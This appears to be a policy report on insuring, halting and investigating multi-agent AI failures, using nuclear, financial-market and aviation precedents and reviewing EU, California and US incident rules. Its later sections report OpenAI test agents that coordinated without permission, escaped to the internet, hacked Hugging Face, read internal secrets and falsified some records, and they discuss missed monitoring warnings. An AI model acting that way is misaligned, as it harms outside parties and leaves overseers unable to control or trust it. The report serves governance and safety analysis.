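After Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and shares what it learns. Devanney's *Why is INPO far more effective than …* credits the Price-Anderson Act, arguing that utilities suddenly realised they were insuring one another and started checking one another's work.

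The amounts at stake in 1979 make this doubtful. A firm could then be charged at most $5 million per reactor for another firm's accident, and Congress did not raise that limit to $63 million until 1988. Claims from Three Mile Island stayed well within the $140 million that private insurers provided. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, but Price-Anderson did not cover that.

Utilities had more to fear from the public and the government, since one more accident could have shut all their plants. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, one of INPO's backers dates the idea for the organization to April and May 1979, within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities created INPO because they recognized that any one utility's actions affect all of them.

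Insurance helped keep utilities in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each site to carry $1.06 billion of property insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The only insurer that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities. The mutual requires its members to join INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). INPO membership is formally voluntary, but a plant that left would struggle to get the insurance it needs to operate.

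INPO's inspections appear demanding. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the Commission's chair calls them "way more intrusive" than the Commission's own inspections. INPO once warned a utility's board and the Commission about problems that managers had ignored, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. Research in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns.

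Its record includes one serious failure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the top of the reactor. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, calls this the most serious US nuclear safety issue since Three Mile Island. A Commission task force concluded in *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* that the plant, the industry and the Commission had failed to follow up on earlier experience. In a leaked confidential report, INPO warned that other plants might also be putting production before safety (described by Schaefer, 2002, in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*).

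New reactor companies provide another test of the theory that shared exposure matters. Reactors under 100 megawatts, the size many startups plan, are exempt from the charge for other firms' accidents. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. This fits the theory, but a company that has never run a reactor has other reasons to wait before joining.

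For AI agents, the nuclear case therefore supports compulsory insurance conditional on inspection more than it supports sharing losses alone. Inspections may be harder to arrange for AI companies than they were for utilities. In 1979 US utilities were mostly regional monopolies that could share information without losing customers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and some might gain from a rival's accident.

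### How a clearing house covers a member that cannot pay

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade and pays if either side fails to. Its members trade with strangers because a fixed order determines whose money it uses first. In September 2018 a Norwegian power trader, Einar Aas, defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden after the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices widened suddenly. The losses fell in this order:

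| Order | Whose money | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defaulter's deposit, called margin | All of it |
| 2 | The clearing house's own capital | €7 million |
| 3 | The fund to which the other members contribute | €107 million |

The third step took about two thirds of the members' fund, which held €168 million according to Varma's *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default*. FIA's *Deconstructing default* reports that the members had refilled it by 17 September. The scheme worked in that every other trader was paid.

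The case also showed that the clearing house had a weak incentive to set margins high enough. It set Aas's margin, but when that proved too small, the other members lost 15 times as much as it did. It let only four members bid for Aas's positions, which may have pushed down the price (*The aftershocks of Einar Aas*). Within days of the default, the clearing house temporarily added about €19 million of its own money, to be spent before the members' fund in any new default (statement on Mondo Visione). It also decided to require larger deposits from individual traders. Sweden's financial regulator later fined it about $36 million for failures in supervising and margining Aas (*Nasdaq whacked with $36 million fine over Aas default*).

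An agent marketplace could use the same order. In the version of the medicines case where the supplier is bankrupt, its unpaid share of the damages is $2 million. If the supplier had left a $300,000 deposit and the marketplace had put up $700,000, the other firms on the marketplace would owe the remaining $1 million. The marketplace should put up enough money that losing it would matter, because it decides who may trade there and how large a deposit to require. The deposit should grow with an agent's open commitments, as margin does.

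### A fund for harm that nobody can trace

A default fund pays a debt when everyone knows who owes it. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner also consider harm for which nobody can identify the responsible firm. They would hold a firm liable for a single program acting on its behalf, much as for an employee. But they argue that individual liability stops making sense when algorithms influence one another so closely that nobody can isolate a wrongful act or the program that committed it. For such cases they propose an industry-funded pool, so that victims do not have to prove which firm was responsible. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, likewise reject the search for a single culprit in such incidents.

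Such a fund could also pay for prevention. In the marketplace with two million agent orders a year and a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million loss, the fund would have to collect $1 million a year, or 50 cents per order, to cover the expected loss. The $400,000 check described earlier would reduce the expected loss to $200,000, so 30 cents per order would cover both the check and the remaining expected loss. No single firm would have paid for the check, but a fund that bears the whole loss has a reason to.

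If the loss came in the first year, the fund would have only about $1 million. It could buy insurance for the rest or, as in the nuclear scheme, charge members afterwards. Spreading $9 million over five years would add 90 cents to each order.

The main danger is that firms would stop keeping records, since the fund would cover losses that nobody could trace. The fund should therefore pay the victim first, then recover the money from any firm that cannot produce its handoff records. Members would share only what it could not recover. A fund suits large losses better than small ones, because drivers who overpaid a few euros for petrol would still not bother to claim.

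### Proposals to make AI insurance compulsory

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a mutual they own together. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned entirely by the firm it covers. Trout expects insurance to improve safety most where accidents are catastrophic and harm third parties, because customers already punish firms whose products hurt them.

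The earlier paper by the same author proposes compulsory insurance alongside capped strict liability that falls only on developers. This suits a nuclear plant, where the operator controls almost everything that can go wrong, but it is a poor fit for harm from interacting agents because marketplaces and deployers would owe nothing and could ignore their part of a shared safeguard. Developers would at least need a right to recover money from them.

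Experts at the October 2026 panel that Keith covered also discussed a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson. Under the proposals, governments would cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues want governments to commit to this in advance, because insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly after the September 2001 attacks that construction projects stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground until governments stepped in.

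None of this would help the drug makers, since a $10 million loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe. For losses of that size, a marketplace's terms could require participants to post a deposit and contribute to a fund.

### Does insurance make firms careless?

Insurance can cause moral hazard, where a firm takes less care because someone else will pay. But it can make a firm take more care if the firm could not have paid for the loss itself. The firm described earlier had only $1 million in assets and would not spend $0.6 million a year on its half of a shared safeguard. If the law makes it insure its full $5 million share of the possible loss, a fair yearly premium is $1.0 million if neither firm has the safeguard (a 20 per cent chance of a loss) and $0.25 million if both do (a 5 per cent chance). The safeguard then saves the firm $0.75 million a year in premiums, more than the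 $0.6 million its half costs.

That depends on the insurer checking that the safeguard exists and pricing it correctly, which insurers do not always do. Cyber insurers have long relied on yearly questionnaires that customers often answer wrongly. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging findings to avoid lawsuits. Compulsory insurance should therefore come with a duty to share such findings.

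Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the more than $90 billion of public damage from the Fukushima disaster with the $47.8 billion that would be available after a similar three-reactor accident in the United States. Trout's 2024 paper replies that bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays, so victims are better off with a cap well above the firm's assets and insurance that covers the full capped amount. This is persuasive for a startup, but a company like Google can pay far more than most caps, so a cap would spare it damages it could pay unless lawmakers set the cap very high. The paper mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which raising the cap would probably not make firms more careful.

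### Setting a price without loss data

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but interacting agents have caused few large losses so far. Nuclear insurers faced the same problem, and Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s these insurers were rating risks with remarkable accuracy, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. AI changes much faster than reactors, so inspections would have to be more frequent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what an agent does, where it works and which customers it could harm.

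Those methods describe one agent at a time. To price correlated failure, an insurer also needs to know how many of its customers depend on the same model, tool or format. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody tracks this systematically. Insurers could get the figures from the bills of materials in the agent registry described earlier.

A policy must also define what counts as an incident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over this, and the medicines case shows why. A policy that pays only when an AI system malfunctions would not cover a loss in which every agent did what its owner specified.

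### Who belongs to the pool?

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counted only 26 utilities on 66 sites as members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), all of which needed government permission to operate. But anyone can release an AI agent, and the firms most likely to cause harm are the least likely to join a fund.

Motor insurance has faced this problem for decades. In Britain every motor insurer must belong to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers and funds this through a levy on its members. Law-abiding drivers therefore pay for the others, which is unfair but protects the victims. The levy also gives insurers a reason to help catch uninsured drivers.

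A marketplace can do the same with its own list of traders. The open environment has no such list, so a levy would have to fall on the services most agents use, such as large model providers, banks and payment services. Firms that run freely downloadable models on their own computers would avoid the levy on model providers, but would still pay when their agents moved money.

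## Stopping a failure while it spreads

Insurance and damages pay for a loss after it has grown to its full size. Stopping the failure early can keep the loss small, but a person or system has to act faster than the failure spreads.

A person can review one agent's order before it goes out. That gets much harder when several firms' agents react to one another, because each reaction sets off others before anyone has finished reading the first. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest seller. That seller raises its price in response, so the agents move to the next one, which does the same. By the time one seller's staff work out why customers keep arriving and leaving, the agents may have switched several more times.

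The loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. If a firm's agents make bad purchases at $50,000 a minute and its staff need 20 minutes to stop them, the firm loses $1 million. An automatic stop that takes ten seconds limits the loss to about $8,300.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, cases of economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority for it, and cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when to restart.

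### Six choices in an emergency rule

| Choice | Options for an agent marketplace | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Orders per minute, cancellations, price swings | The figure looks normal while harm spreads |
| Threshold | For example, five times the usual number of orders | Too low blocks ordinary business, too high acts late |
| Who or what triggers the stop | Software, a named person, or either | Everyone waits for someone else |
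| Reach | One agent, all agents on one model, the whole marketplace | The trouble moves to whatever is still running |
| Restart | After a fixed time, or once someone has found the cause | The same failure resumes |
| Who answers for a needless stop | The operator, a common fund, nobody | The operator stops too late or too readily |

Giving everyone the power to stop something does not ensure that anyone will. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. A rule should therefore give a particular person or firm the duty to stop a failure.

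*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes restricting agents in steps. The response could start by limiting how often particular agents can send requests, or by raising the charges for their transactions, and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

### How the Flash Crash unfolded

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with US markets already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

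High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves, a pattern known in the official report as a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the waiting orders could have pushed the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange reopened with an auction, and the price soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single case cannot prove it.

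The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, firms' own safety limits made the fall worse by leading them to withdraw from the market when buyers were most needed. A stop that protects one firm can therefore deepen a crisis when many firms use it at once.

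Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-speed firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell, so a monitor watching those firms for unusual behaviour might have found nothing wrong.

### Whether halts calm a market

The US already had market-wide halts in 2010, but Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that none took effect that day. The lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9 per cent. Regulators and exchanges then tightened the thresholds, switched to the S&P 500 and added pauses for single shares. The current rules appear in Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and, for single shares, Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020):

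| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Single share | The price fails to return within 15 seconds to a band around its average for the previous five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | A 13% fall | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | A 20% fall | Rest of the day |

The first two market-wide levels do not apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes.

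Level 1 halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market, because price quotes became steadier soon after each reopening. But the group consisted of exchanges, advised by trading firms, so it was judging its members' own system. Prices might also have settled without a halt.

The prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains this "magnet effect" with a model in which investors sell early because they fear being unable to trade during the halt. The same researchers then examined S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market approached the threshold for a halt, trading and volatility rose and further falls became more likely.

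A tight threshold can work badly, as China found in January 2016. It introduced a system that halted trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. The halt took effect on two of the first four days. The second time, the market reached the 7 per cent limit within minutes of reopening, and the government abandoned the system.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, since a halt can frighten traders as it approaches and calm them once it begins. Hui Chen, one of the magnet effect researchers, recommends setting thresholds wide enough to allow for a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs of malfunction as well as price falls. Chen saw no obvious malfunction in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts. The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a trigger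 based on volatility weakens the magnet effect.

AI agents could rush to trade before a halt even faster than people do. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the halt's trigger secret so that agents cannot exploit it. But agents may still discover it by experiment, and outsiders cannot check whether a marketplace applies a secret rule fairly. As a reasonable compromise, the marketplace could give its regulator the exact trigger and publish only what happens during a halt and how trading restarts.

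During the 2020 halts, share exchanges stopped automatically, but the Chicago futures exchange did not receive their data feed. Its staff waited for word on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays. Agents can do a great deal in a minute, so a halt message should go to every connected marketplace at once, in a form software can act on. Marketplaces should also rehearse halts together, as US exchanges do several times a year.

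### Knight Capital and checks before the market

A halt stops careful firms along with the faulty one, so it is better to block bad orders before they reach the market. The US broker Knight Capital failed to do so on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had installed new software incorrectly, which activated an old, defective function that did not detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them.

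Two years earlier, the SEC had adopted its market access rule, which makes brokers check orders, including their customers' orders, before they reach an exchange. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the checks must cover mistaken and duplicate orders, as well as orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer cannot switch them off.

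Knight Capital had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The router was sending almost 19,000 orders for each one it received, so even a crude check would have caught the problem. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule. When firms have a duty to install checks, an auditor or regulator needs to test them before a disaster.

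For AI agents, the equivalent of a broker would have to see an action before it takes effect and be able to refuse it, and the agent must have no easy way around it. Several kinds of firm meet part of this description:

| Firm | What it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sudden surges in activity, signs of hacking | Whether the principal approved a deal |
| Cloud host | Unexpected copies of an agent, heavy computing use | Most of what the agents agree with one another |
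| Marketplace | Duplicate orders, missing deposits, unclear terms | Deals made elsewhere |
| Payment service | Amounts, recipients, spending limits | Harm that involves no payment |

Payment services are the closest match, because they already approve or refuse transactions and most commercial agents need them. But in the medicines case, the purchasing agent caused the damage by cancelling a rental, which may not have involved a payment. Marketplaces should therefore check orders as well, and suppliers of critical backups should ask a person to confirm cancellations.

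### How two aircraft avoid each other

Large passenger aircraft carry collision-avoidance equipment, known as TCAS, that works without a controller or central computer. It queries nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon they will come closest. If a collision looks possible, it alerts the pilots. Then, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, it tells them to climb or descend.

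When both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. The aircraft can belong to rival airlines from different countries, because they need only a common standard.

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were flying towards each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller in charge was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of the controller's warning system and the main telephone line. With less than a minute left, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the Boeing's crew received one to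 descend. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction took priority. Since 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must stop giving that aircraft conflicting instructions. Later TCAS software is also better at reversing its advice when one crew does not follow it.

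AI agents need a similar order of precedence. If a marketplace's software halts an order while one of the buyer's employees tells the buyer's agent to go ahead, the order should stay halted until a named person lifts the halt. The software should also notify staff at both firms of what it has stopped.

The agents' responses also have to be compatible. If the buyer's agent freezes payment while the seller's agent ships the goods, the halt creates a new loss. A standard could instead have the seller hold the goods and the payment service hold the money. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not settle what counts as one. In the medicines case, a safe state would have meant keeping the rental unit.

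The comparison with aviation is imperfect because two pilots both want to avoid a collision, while a firm might trigger a false halt to escape a bad deal. Only the marketplace or another neutral party should therefore be able to halt both sides of a deal.

### Limits, delays and credentials

Spending limits slow the damage while people work out what is happening. In the earlier example, a cap of $5,000 a minute would cut the loss from $1 million to $100,000 if the staff still took 20 minutes. But if 500 firms' agents share a fault, they could together spend $2.5 million a minute without any firm exceeding its cap, so a marketplace also needs a combined limit for agents that use the same model.

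Delays give people a chance to intervene before a transaction becomes final. Reid and colleagues suggest using them to calm feedback loops and to let a principal cancel a mistaken deal. The length of a delay matters less than what happens during it. A 24-hour delay on cancelling the rental unit would have expired at 5:02 p.m. on Saturday, two days before the part arrived. Making the cancellation final only once the part was delivered would have been safer.

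A free right to cancel also invites abuse. An agent could order from 20 sellers and later cancel 19 of the orders. Marketplaces could charge for cancellations unless the principal shows there was an error or fraud, and use long delays only for large or irreversible deals.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials can stop it from acting only if other parties find out in time. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this danger, but they don't suit long-running agents well. Even with a credential that lasts only an hour, an agent spending $50,000 a minute could spend $3 million before it expires.

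Checking with a registry before every large transaction would close that gap, but a registry failure could then stop honest agents too. In August 2013 a fault in a shared data system halted trading in Nasdaq-listed shares for three hours. Small transactions should be able to continue during a registry failure, while large ones wait.

### Halting a marketplace or payment network

A marketplace can halt everything that passes through it, but agents may carry on elsewhere. Payment networks, by contrast, reach across many marketplaces. Hadfield and colleagues suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, but warn that strict controls could drive agents to cryptocurrency, where payments are hard to reverse. They propose training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly approves it. That would help with ordinary commercial agents but not with agents whose owners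 had removed the training.

Whoever operates these halts will have to accept many false alarms. Suppose a 15-minute halt costs a marketplace and its users $20,000, and a spreading failure would cost them $1 million. A halt that would prevent the failure is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 halts would be needless. An operator that had to pay for every false alarm but not for the failure would wait too long to call a halt.

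The law should protect an operator from liability if it halts trading briefly and in good faith, under criteria it has already given to its regulator. A longer halt should need outside approval, and firms should be able to claim compensation if the operator had no reasonable evidence for the halt. Rules filed with the SEC in 2022 provide a useful check by requiring exchanges to analyse and report on every market-wide halt.

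A stop can also reach much further than necessary. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic then trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited, and restored access in stages until 1 July. The gradual restart, tied to evidence of a fix, is worth copying. But developers and platforms should be able to stop one group of agents without cutting off the rest, and should test that ability in advance.

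### Where no one runs the whole system

In the open environment, no operator can halt every agent at once. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought operators together to plan joint halts, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

Besides limiting its own agents, a firm can cut off a harmful agent without knowing who owns it. Hugging Face stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. This defence protects only the firm that has it, and the attackers can move on to another target.

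Stopping agents more widely depends on the services they use. A tool registry can withdraw a compromised tool, a model provider can block an account, and a cloud host can shut down a copy. Perez would require firms to stay able to stop an agent system at every point where that is possible, and would let authorities order a stop at the infrastructure level in an emergency. This is probably the best available answer to agents that copy themselves, which no marketplace can recall, but it would not reliably reach agents running on their owners' computers.

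Some stops will fail, so Perez also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For the medicine storage company, these could be a temperature alarm that rings an employee's phone and a rental contract that only a person can cancel.

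## Reporting and investigating incidents that involve several firms

After a failure is stopped, someone still has to find out what went wrong and warn other firms that run the same risk. This is hard when each firm involved holds only part of the evidence. The best-documented case so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and much of what the public knows about it depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose it.

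### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. Agents that were supposed to work separately instead coordinated without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that OpenAI counted four victims in all.

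This timeline draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, and on Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
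| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert shows that agents have taken over an internal system. OpenAI makes partial repairs and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
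| 19–21 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one last version of the models still running |

OpenAI had warnings well before 10 July, but no one had connected them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July response did not know about the agents' communication, which another team had noticed in May. Companies need a formal way to warn each other, since warnings can get lost even between teams at the same company.

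Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, KQED reports, and it told law enforcement. But it learned whose agents were responsible only five days after it announced the breach, when OpenAI told it.

One firm ran all the agents, which made this case easy in one respect. Once OpenAI looked in the right place, it could match the attack to its own records. If the agents had belonged to five firms, each might have found a few odd requests in its logs and no sign of a joint attack.

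### An inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

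OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and invited them back twice when they needed more. METR considers this an excellent precedent. It also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for access to the next inquiry is in much the same position as an auditor who depends on a client for the next contract.

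Employees who deal with investigators may also be at risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company's complaint was about how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

Public authorities got involved later. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena that month, California issued one on 1 October (CNA, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*), and Delaware had served one by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The Federal Trade Commission and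 a Senate subcommittee also opened inquiries.

State attorneys general can subpoena evidence that METR could not obtain. But Alabama, for example, is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection law, not how to prevent another attack. An attorney general can also settle a case without publishing a technical explanation, so other AI companies may learn little from these inquiries.

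### Europe's reporting rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system on the EU market to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider usually has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

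The duty in Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty will have little effect until those rules apply.

Even in full force, it would probably not cover either the July attack or the spoiled medicines. OpenAI's unreleased research model was not a high-risk system on the market. The loss of $10 million worth of medicines may well count as serious harm to property, but the list of high-risk uses does not include an agent that buys spare parts.

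The form of the report is also a problem. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues objected that the draft assumes that each incident involves one system and one event. In the medicines case, three providers could each report that their own agent had worked as specified, and an official reading the reports separately would see no incident. Harm can also build up over many events. The critics cite a 2025 cyberattack in which attackers gave an AI model a series of tasks that each looked harmless.

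Part of this could be fixed easily by adding a field to the template for the other firms whose agents took part, and by giving all reports on the same incident a shared number. Adding up small losses with a common cause is harder, because no single provider sees them all. To add them up, the authority also needs reports from marketplaces, customers and researchers, but the critics found no structured way for outsiders to submit them.

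Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was never placed on the market. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, so this cutoff is hard to apply to the incident.

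### California's SB 53

California requires large developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if people are in imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

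A state official testified at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories require physical injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

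That last category comes closest to fitting. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so it is debatable whether the test was designed to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. But the state would still have had to find a higher risk of catastrophe. The state has little chance of detecting a pattern early under a law that collects reports only after that judgment.

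The 15-day limit has its own weakness, because it runs from discovery and the deadline therefore depends on what counts as discovery. If the law had covered the attack, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, would have made the report due on 4 August. Counting from the first warning on 26 May would have made it due on 10 June, a month before the break-in. A rule should count the 15 days from when staff first see an agent cross a boundary, even if the company does not yet understand why it happened.

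### What Washington asks for

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, announced in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The announcement described no means of monitoring compliance or punishing violations, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force's head has said it is considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*), and its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

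On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if this harms nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

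This is a better definition than California's, because it covers internal tests and doesn't require a death. It would have covered the July attack and probably the warnings in May. But the practices treat an action caused by an adversary's hidden instructions as "instructed", which means it can't be the primary cause of a control incident. So if one firm's agent tricked another firm's agent into sending money, the second agent's payment might not qualify.

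Victims of these incidents get less attention. An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that about half of the AI companies' known incidents reached an outside party, while NIST's practices are written for organisations that train or test agents. The executive sells security products, but Hugging Face was an outside party affected in this way.

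| Rule | July 2026 attack | Spoiled medicines |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Not covered: the main model was not a high-risk system on the market | Not covered: buying spare parts is not a high-risk use |
| California, SB 53 | Not reportable, according to the state | Not covered: no injury, and the law binds frontier developers |
| US federal practices | A control incident, but reporting is voluntary | Not covered: no agent broke through a control |

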